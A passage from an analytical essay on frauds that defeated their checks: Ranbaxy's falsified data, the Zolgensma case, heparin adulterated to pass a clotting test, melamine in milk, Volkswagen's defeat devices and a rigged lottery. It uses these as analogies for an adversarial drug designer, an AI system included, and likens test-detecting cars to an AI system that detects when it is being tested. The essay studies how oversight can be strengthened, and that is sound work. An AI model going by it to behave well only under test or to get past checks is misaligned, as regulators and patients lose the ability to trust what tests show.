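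FDA generally let one drug into the United States, an antiviral that nobody else supplied there. It did not recall the stock in pharmacies. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib Facilities*, the agency had no evidence that the drugs had harmed anyone, and it strongly advised patients not to interrupt their treatment.

In February 2009, the FDA applied the fraud policy only to applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. The company had to show that those data were sound before the agency would review them. The FDA (2009) announced that the plant had falsified data in approved and pending applications, but said it had no evidence that the drugs on sale failed their specifications. That statement was hard to reconcile with the agency's own Sotret result. By 2013, the head of its criminal investigations office was saying that some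 lots from the plant had been defective in strength, purity or quality, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. It is unknown how many other lots were defective, and false data make this hard to establish afterwards.

In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It had to keep drugs from the affected plants off the American market until the plants met US standards, hire outside experts to audit its applications, withdraw those with false data and set up an office of data reliability. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013) lists one count of selling adulterated drugs, two of failing to file required reports and four of making false statements to the FDA. The 2013 settlement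 came to $500 million, with $150 million for the criminal charges and $350 million for the civil claims. Prosecutors charged no executives.

Ranbaxy went on selling drugs from other plants throughout. In November 2011 the FDA let it launch the first generic version of Lipitor, the cholesterol drug. The generic brought in $600 million in six months. Ranbaxy had planned to make it at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted, but the agency let the company switch to a factory in the United States. The FDA said it had to judge each facility separately. That fits poorly with its 1991 argument that fraud in one part of a company casts doubt on the rest. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* records that the agency barred two more of the company's Indian plants from supplying the American market, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014.

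### AveXis and the mice

The FDA dealt with false data very differently in 2019. On 24 May it approved Zolgensma, a $2.1 million gene therapy for small children with spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of death in infants. On 28 June the manufacturer, a Novartis subsidiary called AveXis, told the agency that someone had manipulated animal data in the application.

The data came from a test of the product's potency in mice. According to BioSpace's *Kaspar Brothers Impeded Internal Investigation into Data Manipulation, Novartis Claims*, the changes mainly concerned the dates on which some of the mice had died. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis* reports that a whistleblower had alleged that the manipulation took place at the company's San Diego laboratory. Novartis's investigators then compared each mouse's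 raw data sheet with its cage card. Novartis dismissed two senior executives who, it said, could not credibly explain the revisions and inconsistencies (Brennan, 2019, *Novartis Blames Zolgensma Data Manipulation on Two Fired Senior Executives*).

FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* explains why the agency left Zolgensma on the market. The manipulated data were a small part of the application, the company had used them to develop its production process, and they did not change the agency's view that the human trials showed benefits outweighing the risks. This reasoning is mostly sound when the threat is someone falsifying data, because the evidence from children in a trial does not depend on the mouse data.

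*FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019) quotes an internal FDA memo in which Wilson Bryan, an agency official, called the mouse test "critical" for comparing the Phase I version of the product with the Phase III version. If the two versions differed more than the test suggested, the early trial would be weaker evidence about the product that went on sale. Bryan nevertheless believed that the FDA would have approved Zolgensma in the end.

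AveXis had known of the problem since 14 March, 71 days before the approval. Bryan wrote that if the company had told the FDA before the approval, the decision would have come after the agency's target date of 31 May. Novartis said that the investigation was complicated and that the approval had not influenced the timing of its report. The FDA warned of civil or criminal penalties, but in March 2020 it closed the case without imposing any. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, observed that other companies might conclude that they could keep quiet until after approval, a concern much like the one the commenter had raised in 1991.

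An FDA spokesman told Brennan that problems with data usually come from poor controls rather than deception. He may well be right, but his remark also shows that the agency starts by assuming honest error.

### Gaps, colleagues and punishment

The false data at Ranbaxy and AveXis came to light because the records did not match the facts and someone could compare them. WHO inspectors looked for patients and could not find them. Thakur's staff compared internal data with the company's submissions. Novartis checked data sheets against cage cards. An adversarial designer who submits true data leaves no such mismatch. Testing the product itself, as the FDA did with Sotret, still has some value, but only if the harm shows up in a property the laboratory measures.

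Falsifiers usually need help, and helpers can talk. If each of n people who know about a fraud has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2%, the chance that at least one person reports the fraud is about 10% when five people know of it and 87% when a hundred do. Thakur said that the fraud was common knowledge among Ranbaxy's senior managers, so by this formula it should have come out early. But the formula assumes that people decide independently, and an employee who has watched a colleague lose his job for asking questions is less likely to ask any. Thakur hired a guard for his house. He received about $48.6 million from the settlement, but he had contacted the FDA almost two years before he learned that the law rewards whistleblowers, so the money can't have motivated his first message.

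If the designer is an AI system whose purpose nobody else knows, there is no one who could report it, and rewards for whistleblowers don't change that. A group of people who planned the harm together would face the same risk of betrayal as any other conspiracy.

Regulators can deter a company that wants money by catching it more often or fining it more. Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from its criminal conduct, and the criminal penalty was $150 million. With that gain and penalty, a company that cared only about profit would break even if it expected to be caught two times in three. If the penalty is taken to be the whole $500 million settlement, the break-even chance falls to one in five, although the civil part of the settlement covered a wider set of sales, whose profits are not in the $100 million.

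A designer who wants to harm patients does not weigh a fine against profit, though a human designer might still fear prison. If an AI system had designed the drug, the sponsor would pay the fine even though it had told the truth. The threat of a fine would give the sponsor a reason to examine the drug more carefully before selling it, but that helps only with flaws the sponsor can find.

The 1991 fraud policy would not apply either, because there would be no wrongful conduct to trigger it and no untrue statement for a validity assessment to find. Its reasoning about patterns could still be useful later. If investigators traced one harmful drug to its designer's intentions, the FDA would have good grounds to doubt everything else from the same source. But the policy only provides a procedure for questioning data, and the FDA would need to question the products themselves.

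## Heparin in 2008: an adulterant that passed the official test

The heparin case of 2008 is probably the closest medicine has come to a product designed to pass its test. As far as anyone has shown, the manufacturers ran the official tests and reported what they found, unlike Ranbaxy, which misled the FDA by lying about its tests. The heparin passed because someone had diluted its active ingredient with a cheap substance that had much the same effect in the test.

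Heparin stops blood from clotting. Doctors have used it since the 1930s, and millions of Americans receive it each year, including during dialysis and before heart surgery. Most of it comes from pig intestines. According to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), more than half of the world's finished heparin began in China. Small workshops there extracted crude heparin, consolidators bought and mixed batches from many of them, and factories refined the mixture into the active ingredient.

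### A test of effect, not composition

A pharmacopoeia test is a published standard test of a drug's identity, strength or purity. In the United States, the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a non-governmental body, sets these standards, and the law treats a drug that fails them as adulterated. USP first published a standard for heparin in 1950.

Heparin is a mixture of sugar chains that differ in length and chemical detail. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, give this as the reason no simple standard of identity existed. Doctors wanted heparin for its effect on clotting, so the test for strength compared how well a sample delayed clotting with how well a known good sample did.

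This seemed to guard against dilution too. As *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* points out, the test rested on an assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and would therefore fail. Suppose that a share s of the sample is foreign material, and that a is the foreign material's effect on clotting compared with heparin's. If the two effects simply add up, the sample's strength, as a fraction of pure heparin's, is

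(1 − s) + s × a.

An inert filler has none of heparin's effect on clotting, so a sample with 20% filler has 80% of the proper strength and would fail a test that required 90%. If the filler had half of heparin's effect, the same sample would reach 90% and pass. If it had the full effect, any amount would pass. These figures are invented, but they show that the test could miss fillers that affected clotting.

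The adulterant found in heparin in 2008 was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a common dietary supplement for sore joints. The FDA (2008) said at a press briefing in March that OSCS mimicked heparin's activity and so looked like heparin in the standard tests. It made up about 2% to 50% of the active ingredient in some of the affected samples.

The purity tests also missed the adulterant. They checked for stray proteins, fats and DNA, but not for foreign sugars, according to HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008). These checks were sensible for catching honest errors, since a careless factory might leave such impurities behind when it processes pig intestine. OSCS does not come from pig intestine, and nobody had thought to test for it.

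### Five minutes after the injection

In early January 2008, a children's hospital reported that patients on dialysis were having sudden reactions, with swollen faces, racing hearts and falling blood pressure. The FDA at first suspected a medical device. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began looking for similar cases elsewhere and within two days saw a possible link to heparin from Baxter, one of the two main US suppliers. Baxter recalled nine batches on 17 January.

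The CDC eventually found 152 reactions in 113 patients in 13 states, going back to November 2007. In dialysis patients, the reactions came an average of five minutes after exposure to heparin, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician of the CDC's study. Investigators compared 21 dialysis centres that had seen reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 centres with reactions used Baxter's heparin, but only one of the 23 without reactions did. If the brand had nothing to do with the reactions, the chance that all 21 affected centres would be among the 22 Baxter users would be about one in 90 billion.

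By early February, Baxter wanted to recall almost all its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait because a sudden shortage could also have killed people, and the other main supplier, APP, needed time to increase production. Meanwhile, the agency advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to use the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch the patient. Baxter extended the recall at the end of the month.

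By then the investigators knew which product was causing trouble but not what was in it. The FDA lacked some of the equipment and expertise to find out, so it called in outside scientists. Two of them were paid consultants to companies associated with the contaminated heparin, and the GAO later criticised the agency for not properly addressing such conflicts of interest. In specialised testing, the people best able to examine a product often work for the industry that makes it.

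The scientists used orthogonal tests, which measure the same thing by different physical principles. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records how a sample's atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field, which depends on the structure of the molecules around them. Contaminated samples gave a signal that pure heparin does not. Capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move through a thin tube in an electric field, also detected the contaminant. According to *Researchers Identify Heparin Chemical Contaminant* (2008), the team combined NMR with a method that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. They found a known impurity of heparin and a second molecule that closely resembled heparin and was almost certainly OSCS. Researchers confirmed this by making OSCS and showing that it matched.

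The FDA published screening methods on 6 March and identified the contaminant as OSCS on 17 March, ten weeks after it first heard of the reactions. Once chemists had a test that the adulterer had not prepared for, they could quickly tell contaminated batches from clean ones. Companies that tested stored heparin found OSCS in crude material from as early as May 2006, about 18 months before the first reactions in the CDC's study.

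### How many people it hurt

The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events from heparin that occurred in February 2008, compared with 13 for February 2007 and 7 for February 2009. Publicity may have encouraged some of the reports, but it cannot explain the cluster that started the investigation. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives a total of 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts the deaths at more than 100 in North America alone.

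These totals do not show how many people the contaminant killed. None of the CDC's 113 patients died. The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths among people who had received heparin and judged heparin the "probable or likely" cause of three, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a batch number. Investigators could connect five of the deaths with contaminated heparin, and they rated two of those as possibly due to heparin and the other three as unlikely or impossible to assess. Many of the patients had several serious illnesses, any of which might have killed them.

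The contaminant almost certainly caused the reactions. Laboratory work showed how it could trigger them, and in 98.5% of the CDC's cases with batch information, the treatment centre had contaminated heparin in stock. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the CDC's study was further confirmation, MIT News reported. The evidence strongly links the contaminant to the reactions as a group, but for nearly every individual death, the evidence that it was the cause is weak. The true number of deaths it caused could be well below the usual figures, or above them if doctors attributed some deaths to the patient's illness and never reported them.

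*Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text*, a study of one hospital's records, found a rise in sudden drops in blood pressure after patients received heparin. The nurses and doctors who recorded the drops had not connected them to the drug. The rise began before 2006, earlier than anyone has found OSCS, so contamination may not explain all of it, but the drops became less common when heparin was recalled.

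At least ten countries, including the United States, found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany saw more reactions than usual. Experts attributed this to differences in the type of heparin, how doctors gave it and how countries collected reports. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, thought it likely that millions of American patients received the contaminated drug. Even if only one million did, the 785 serious reports amount to fewer than one per thousand patients. The harm came quickly in the people it affected, but for a long time it was too rare or too scattered for anyone to see a pattern.

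### Who did it, and why nobody knows

The motive was probably money. Heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to make as OSCS, according to Pew. An industry insider estimated that the adulterers used one to three tons of OSCS and made $1 million to $3 million. Disease had reduced China's pig herds, and the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. The adulteration began at least a year before the price rise, so the rise cannot fully explain it, but it would explain why the adulterers added more. FDA investigators believe that makers of crude heparin increasingly added OSCS to cut costs.

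In March 2008, the FDA still would not say whether the contamination was deliberate. Later work strongly suggests that it was. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concluded that someone had added the contaminants intentionally in the first steps of production. The GAO cites one group of researchers who thought the adulterer had chosen the substance by rational design, knowing how it affected clotting. Others suggested it might have come from a by-product of heparin manufacture, but another study analysed by-products supplied by Baxter and found that unlikely. If the first group is right, someone with a fair knowledge of chemistry studied the official test and looked for the cheapest substance that would pass it.

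Nobody has established who adulterated the heparin, where they worked or whether they knew that the mixture could hurt people. The FDA concluded that the contamination had not happened in the United States and asked to run a criminal investigation in China. Chinese officials refused and denied that the contamination had happened there. Two consolidators would not give FDA inspectors full access, and one kept them out of its laboratory and records. The FDA still gave both inspections its best rating, "no action indicated". Eighteen years later, IANS (2026) reported that no one had been held accountable.

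Baxter's ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou called SPL-CZ. The FDA had approved the plant as a supplier without visiting it, partly because staff had confused it with another site in the agency's database. Baxter did not audit the plant until 2007, three years after it started buying there. The Chinese authorities had classified SPL-CZ as a chemical plant, so the country's drug regulator had probably never inspected it.

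An inspection of the plant might not have caught the adulteration. Investigators later found OSCS in the crude heparin that consolidators sold to the plant, so its staff may have been working honestly with material that someone had already diluted. Inspectors who came after the crisis criticised the plant's checks on incoming raw materials, and an earlier inspection could have led to better ones. But as long as the official test was the best one in general use, stricter testing would have meant repeating a test that did not detect OSCS.

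### A new standard, and what it looks for

USP rewrote its heparin standard in three stages, in 2008, 2009 and 2014. The first took effect in June 2008, three months after scientists identified OSCS. Szajek and colleagues describe the main changes.

| Test | What it measures | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NMR (2008) | The structure of the molecules | Shows heparin's own pattern, and signals that heparin should not give |
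| Capillary electrophoresis (2008) | How molecules move in an electric field | Separates OSCS from heparin; chromatography later replaced it because factories found that easier |
| Chromatography (2009) | How tightly molecules stick to a charged column | Separates OSCS and some other impurities from heparin |
| New strength test (2009) | The effect on two clotting enzymes, through the route by which heparin works | Replaces the old clotting test; the two results must nearly agree |
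| Molecular weight (2014) | The mix of long and short chains | Shows whether the mix is typical of heparin |

Reports of reactions had returned to their normal level by April 2008, two months before the first revision of the standard took effect. The recalls and emergency screening methods were therefore probably mostly responsible for ending the spike, although Szajek and colleagues credit the new standard. The standard has since helped to keep the contaminant out.

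Regulators had reason to prepare for another heparin adulterant, since The Gold Sheet's *Heparin Adulteration Triggered Pharmaceutical Identity Crisis* reported rumours that someone might be trying to devise one. Yet some of the new rules cover only the last one, OSCS. The FDA's 2013 guidance on crude heparin asks companies to confirm that it comes from pigs and to check that it contains no OSCS, as *New FDA Guideline on Quality of Heparin* explains. These checks will not necessarily reveal a different adulterant.

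The revised standard is better in this respect. Its NMR test requires certain parts of the spectrum to be empty, so a signal there counts against a sample even if the chemist can't identify the cause. A test for OSCS looks for one known contaminant, whereas the full set of tests checks that the sample is heparin and nothing else. The full set is much harder to defeat because a substitute would have to resemble heparin in structure, charge, chain length and effect on two enzymes at once, and by then it might cost as much as heparin. USP's leaders also discussed a large library of chemical readings that would let inspectors identify ingredients on the spot. The FDA began choosing some imported ingredients for testing according to how much an adulterator might gain from them.

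NMR testing stopped OSCS from passing as heparin, but laboratories could still run the test badly or falsify its results. In 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to a Chinese contract laboratory that used NMR to test heparin for OSCS. Brennan (2017), in *Chinese Heparin Contamination Questions Return With New FDA Warning Letter*, reported that the laboratory's equipment had failed a check of whether it could detect OSCS. The laboratory had not investigated the failure or asked whether its earlier results were reliable. One analyst said that he deleted old data to make room for new data.

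The FDA's own checks found contaminated heparin after the standard changed. By June 2010 it had collected 141 samples of imported heparin, and three contained OSCS, including one from December 2008. FDA's *Import Alert 55-03*, still in force in 2026, lets the agency refuse heparin from companies that cannot show that they test adequately and trace their supplies. According to Singh Deo (2026), the FDA tests imported heparin case by case. A company that uses its own method instead of USP's must show that the method can detect OSCS in a sample deliberately spiked with it.

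The supply chain has changed less. China controls 74% of heparin's raw or key starting materials, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pharma Choke Point* (2026). The FDA has been encouraging companies to bring back heparin made from cattle, which would widen the supply and might reduce the temptation to adulterate the drug when pigs are scarce.

### Melamine, the same trick in milk

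In the same year, Chinese infants developed kidney stones after drinking formula that contained melamine, a chemical used to make plastics. About 300,000 fell ill and six died. Dealers had watered down milk and added melamine so that the diluted milk would pass a test for protein.

The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiplying the result by 6.38. Milk with 0.5% nitrogen therefore reads as about 3.2% protein. Adding one part of water to four parts of milk lowers the nitrogen to 0.4% and the reading to about 2.6%. Anything that brings the nitrogen back to 0.5% restores the reading, even melamine, which is rich in nitrogen but contains no protein.

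The nitrogen test works well on unadulterated milk, where nearly all the nitrogen is in protein, just as the clotting test worked well on unadulterated heparin. Both tests measured one property as a proxy for what the buyer wanted. The proxy was reliable only while nobody had a reason to supply that property some other way, and anyone could learn from the published test which property to supply.

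The FDA had a warning in March 2007, when it found melamine in pet food. Woodcock recalled that discovery when she announced the heparin result a year later. Melamine still got into milk after the pet food discovery. A regulator that learns of a weak test in one industry has good reason to look for the same weakness in tests of other products, because adulterers can learn of it too.

### An easier problem than an adversarial designer

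Like an adversarial designer, the people who diluted heparin and milk changed the product rather than the records. Contaminated heparin was the same in the laboratory and in the clinic, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently when they detected a test. The tests measured the wrong property, so even true records gave no sign of the fraud, and checking them at Baxter would not have revealed it.

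Unlike an adversarial designer, both groups of adulterators wanted money. They gained nothing from making customers sick, since illness was the one thing likely to end the business, but they also had no reason to spend much on making their product safe. Doctors could notice the harm because heparin patients reacted within minutes and babies developed a disease rare at their age. The heparin adulteration was discovered through the harm it did, and a test detected it only afterwards. The fraud might have lasted far longer if the harm had been less striking, as the 18 months before the first known cluster suggest.

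The adulterers also had only one important test to beat. The orthogonal tests caught OSCS because nobody had prepared for them. Those tests are now in the published standard, so a future adulterer can read them. Passing them all would be expensive, which would probably deter someone who wants to profit from a cheap substitute, but not an adversarial designer who did not care about profit. The FDA's plan to buy and test more drugs from 2026 would be more useful against both if it included some tests that are not in the published standard.

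Even then, these tests would reveal less about a new medicine than they did about heparin. USP could test whether a sample was really heparin because doctors had used the genuine drug for about seventy years and chemists had reference samples of it. With a new medicine, the reference sample is the designer's own product. A batch that matches it in every orthogonal test is what the designer meant to make, so the comparison can't reveal harm that the designer intended.

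## Products that behaved differently when tested: Volkswagen and a rigged lottery

Volkswagen went further than whoever adulterated the heparin by selling diesel cars that detected an emissions test and cut their emissions until it ended. Eddie Tipton, who worked for an association of American lotteries, wrote software that drew winning numbers fairly on all but a few evenings. Both knew in advance how people would check their products.

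### Three diesel cars on the road

The official American emissions test takes place indoors. The car's driving wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule lasts about 31 minutes and never goes above 92 km/h. The schedule is public, so a manufacturer knows exactly what the car will have to do.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road instead. European researchers had already found that diesels in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It expected tests of American diesels to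 demonstrate this.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team rented two cars and got a third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare them. They fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyser and drove it over five routes in California: a Los Angeles highway, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars on rollers in its certification laboratory.

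| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Vehicle B | 5 to 20 | A little over a third of the limit |
| Vehicle C | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later made clear that Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens.

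Emissions should, if anything, have been lower in the road tests, since the cars started with warm engines and the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. The engineers looked for technical explanations. Vehicle A emitted 19% to 90% more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but that is far too little to explain a factor of 15. They also warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed a huge gap between laboratory and road emissions but not whether anyone had intended it, and the European results had made such gaps look almost normal.

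The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that December. The EPA and the Air Resources Board kept pressing for an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in all normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

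Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of these cars in the United States since 2008, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If each covered 12,000 miles a year, together they would emit about 400 tonnes of nitrogen oxides annually at the legal limit of 0.07 grams a mile, and about 6,000 tonnes at 15 times the limit. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a plausible range of 10 to 150.

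The fraud came to light because someone measured the exhaust. No doctor or statistician could have found those 59 deaths in death records, because more than two million Americans die each year.

### Taking away the timetable

Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests for defeat devices, the legal term for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Manufacturers can't easily write software to recognise tests whose details they don't know.

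The European Commission had begun work on new emissions tests before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues report that after two years of study, its experts favoured two options: keeping the car on rollers but generating a random schedule of speeds for each test, or driving it on the road with portable instruments. A random schedule would defeat software that recognises the standard one, but a car might still detect that it was on rollers. A road test gives the car much less to detect, because the test is ordinary driving.

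The evidence for road testing was growing. ICCT (2014) gathered data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Most of the data came from members of the group that was preparing the European road test. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test, though at first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

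The new tests seem to have worked fairly well. Diesel models approved under the European road-test rules have generally emitted much less nitrogen oxide in real driving than earlier ones. In January 2017 the EPA used results from its expanded testing to accuse Fiat Chrysler of hiding software that raised emissions from about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder put five Fiat Chrysler diesels through the same combination of laboratory and road tests that had exposed Volkswagen (*On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). But road tests also have rules about temperature, speed and driving style, so a manufacturer can still design for the range they cover.

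How much an unannounced test can achieve depends on how often the product misbehaves. If it does so in a share f of normal use, the formula for whistleblowers at Ranbaxy also gives the chance that n random checks catch it at least once:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Volkswagen's cars polluted on nearly every trip, so f was close to 1 and a single drive was almost enough to detect the problem. The same approach would probably have failed with Tipton's software because it misbehaved so rarely.

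### Four evenings in three years

Tipton joined the Multi-State Lottery Association in 2003 and eventually became its information-security director. The association ran games for dozens of lotteries and built computers that drew winning numbers for some of them, and Tipton wrote the software for those computers.

Forgrave, in *The man who cracked the lottery*, explains how a draw was supposed to work. The computer took a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation in the surrounding air, and used it as a seed, the starting number for an algorithm that produces a long, random-looking series. The same seed always gives the same series, so the draw is only as unpredictable as the seed, and nobody can predict background radiation.

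Tipton added code that replaced the seed when three conditions were met. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the date had to be the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, it had to fall on a Wednesday or Saturday, and the time had to be after 8 p.m. If so, the program calculated its seeds from facts that Tipton knew, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game.

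In one Iowa game, this cut the number of possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Before a suitable draw, Tipton set the clock on a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program over and over, and wrote down the results. He gave lists to his brother and a friend, who bought tickets, and at least once he bought a ticket himself.

An outside firm had reviewed and approved the software, but investigators in Wisconsin compared the approved version with the one in the machines and found that someone had replaced a file. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told them that Tipton said he had inserted his own file even though an outside auditor watched online as he compiled the code in front of a camera. The file had the same size as the original and the same checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents to reveal changes. Schneier (2016) pointed out in *Hacking Lottery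 Machines* that the predictable numbers appeared only after the audit.

The certificate was therefore accurate, but it described a file that the lottery was not using. Testing the numbers the machines produced would not have stopped the fraud, though better control over what was installed on them might have.

### Why the numbers looked random

Testers usually check a number generator by running it many times and looking for patterns, such as numbers that come up too often. This is a black-box test, which observes what a product does without examining how it works. If a laboratory had run Tipton's altered program a million times on an ordinary day, every result would have come from the Geiger counter and the program would have passed. A laboratory that worked office hours and did not change the computer's clock would never have seen a rigged draw, because the new code did nothing before 8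 p.m.

Counting how often each number came up in the real draws would not have revealed the rigging either. Wisconsin's Megabucks game drew six numbers out of 49 twice a week. There were 314 draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010, and the investigators identified four that met Tipton's conditions. Each number should come up about 38 times in 314 draws, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about six. Four rigged draws can add at most four to any number's count, which is well within the normal variation.

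By the formula above, with f = 4/314, an inspector would have had to attend 54 randomly chosen draws for an even chance of seeing a rigged one. Even at a rigged draw, the inspector would have seen six ordinary-looking numbers. An analyser can detect a polluting car's emissions, but a single lottery result looks the same whether it came from ten million possibilities or a few hundred.

A black-box test could have found the fraud if the tester had known where to look. With the clock set to one of Tipton's evenings, repeated draws would soon have started to produce the same results. If there are N equally likely results, the chance of at least one repeat in k draws is roughly

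1 − e^(−k(k−1)/2N).

The chance of at least one repeated result is about 98% for 50 draws from 300 possible results, but about 1 in 9,000 for 50 honest draws in the Iowa game. A tester who suspected the clock could have tried all 365 dates on all seven days of the week. At 50 draws for each combination, that is about 128,000 draws, which is little work for a computer. But nobody had a reason to suspect the clock, and Tipton could have used almost anything else the computer could read.

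### A ticket, a tip and an old computer

The fraud was exposed because Tipton needed to collect his winnings. At a Des Moines petrol station in December 2010, a man in a hooded sweatshirt bought a ticket that won $16.5 million. Nobody claimed the prize for almost a year. Then a Canadian lawyer rang the Iowa Lottery with the ticket's serial number but described the wrong clothes, and later admitted he was acting for someone else. Less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust that benefited a company in Belize. Iowa required winners to identify themselves, so the lottery refused to pay and asked for an investigation.

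The investigation made no progress until October 2014, when investigators released the shop's video and several of Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice. One of them, in Maine, knew him because he had spent a week there doing a security audit. A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, although the prosecutor, Rob Sand, wrongly believed that he had used a memory stick to install a program that later deleted itself.

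A caller from Texas then told Sand that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery, about ten years earlier. Investigators collected the records of some 45,000 winning tickets and compared them with the brothers' phone records and Facebook friends, according to Artful Living. They found more suspicious wins in several states. NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* reports that all six prizes linked to Tipton by then had been drawn on 23 November or 29 December. That pattern became obvious only after investigators had separated the winners who knew Tipton from all the others.

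Investigators still did not know how Tipton had rigged the draws. Every other machine from that period that they located had been wiped when it went out of service, Sand said in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022). Wisconsin had stored its three machines without wiping them. A forensic specialist reverse-engineered their software and found the extra code, which Tipton had not hidden. The specialist rewrote part of it in plain language, which took 21 lines. When the investigators recreated the four suspect draws on the original machines, they got the same winning numbers.

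Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. Also in June, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that the tampering charge from his first trial had come too late, because the state had not shown that it had investigated diligently. Justia's *State v. Tipton* (2017) summarises the ruling.

An audit of the association after Tipton's arrest found weak security and oversight. According to Fox Business' *Memo*, the Iowa Lottery's head of security recommended in August 2015 that the lottery suspend four games because it could not be sure they were fair. The chief executive refused because the auditor had found no sign that anyone was exploiting the weaknesses at the time and Tipton's machines were already out of use. The lottery eventually stopped using the association's number generators.

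### How far medicine resembles a car or a lottery

A drug's designer also knows most of the tests in advance, because the FDA publishes its requirements and the sponsor writes the plan for each trial. Doctors select the patients in a trial and watch them more closely than most patients who take the drug later, so a trial differs from normal use somewhat as a laboratory run differs from a drive through Los Angeles. These are good reasons to keep testing and observing a medicine after approval, partly in ways the sponsor cannot foresee. The FDA's plan to buy drugs from pharmacies would provide some of this testing. It would be most useful for finding batches that differ from what the agency approved, as the software on the Wisconsin machines differed from the certified version.

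Volkswagen and Tipton each relied on a program that read a sensor or a clock and switched behaviour accordingly. A medicine has no program and cannot detect the date. Volkswagen's car is much more like an AI system that detects when it is being tested than like a medicine. The two cases show what designers can do with software, but they are not evidence that anyone could do the same with a drug.

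Patients also respond differently to the same dose, whereas Tipton's code did the same thing every time its conditions were met. This variation makes it harder for a designer to be sure of passing a test, but it makes the regulator's job harder too. Three cars were enough to raise the alarm about Volkswagen because the analyser gave a clear reading and the excess was enormous. With a medicine, a regulator often has to compare large groups of patients to tell a harmful effect from chance.

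A drug's designer would also have less chance to rehearse than Tipton or Volkswagen did, which favours the regulator. Tipton could run his program in private as often as he liked before a draw, and Volkswagen could put its cars on rollers to see whether they passed. A drug's designer cannot test the drug beforehand on the population that will eventually take it, and doctors and regulators watch the first large trial. The designer would have to rely on predictions, which might be wrong.

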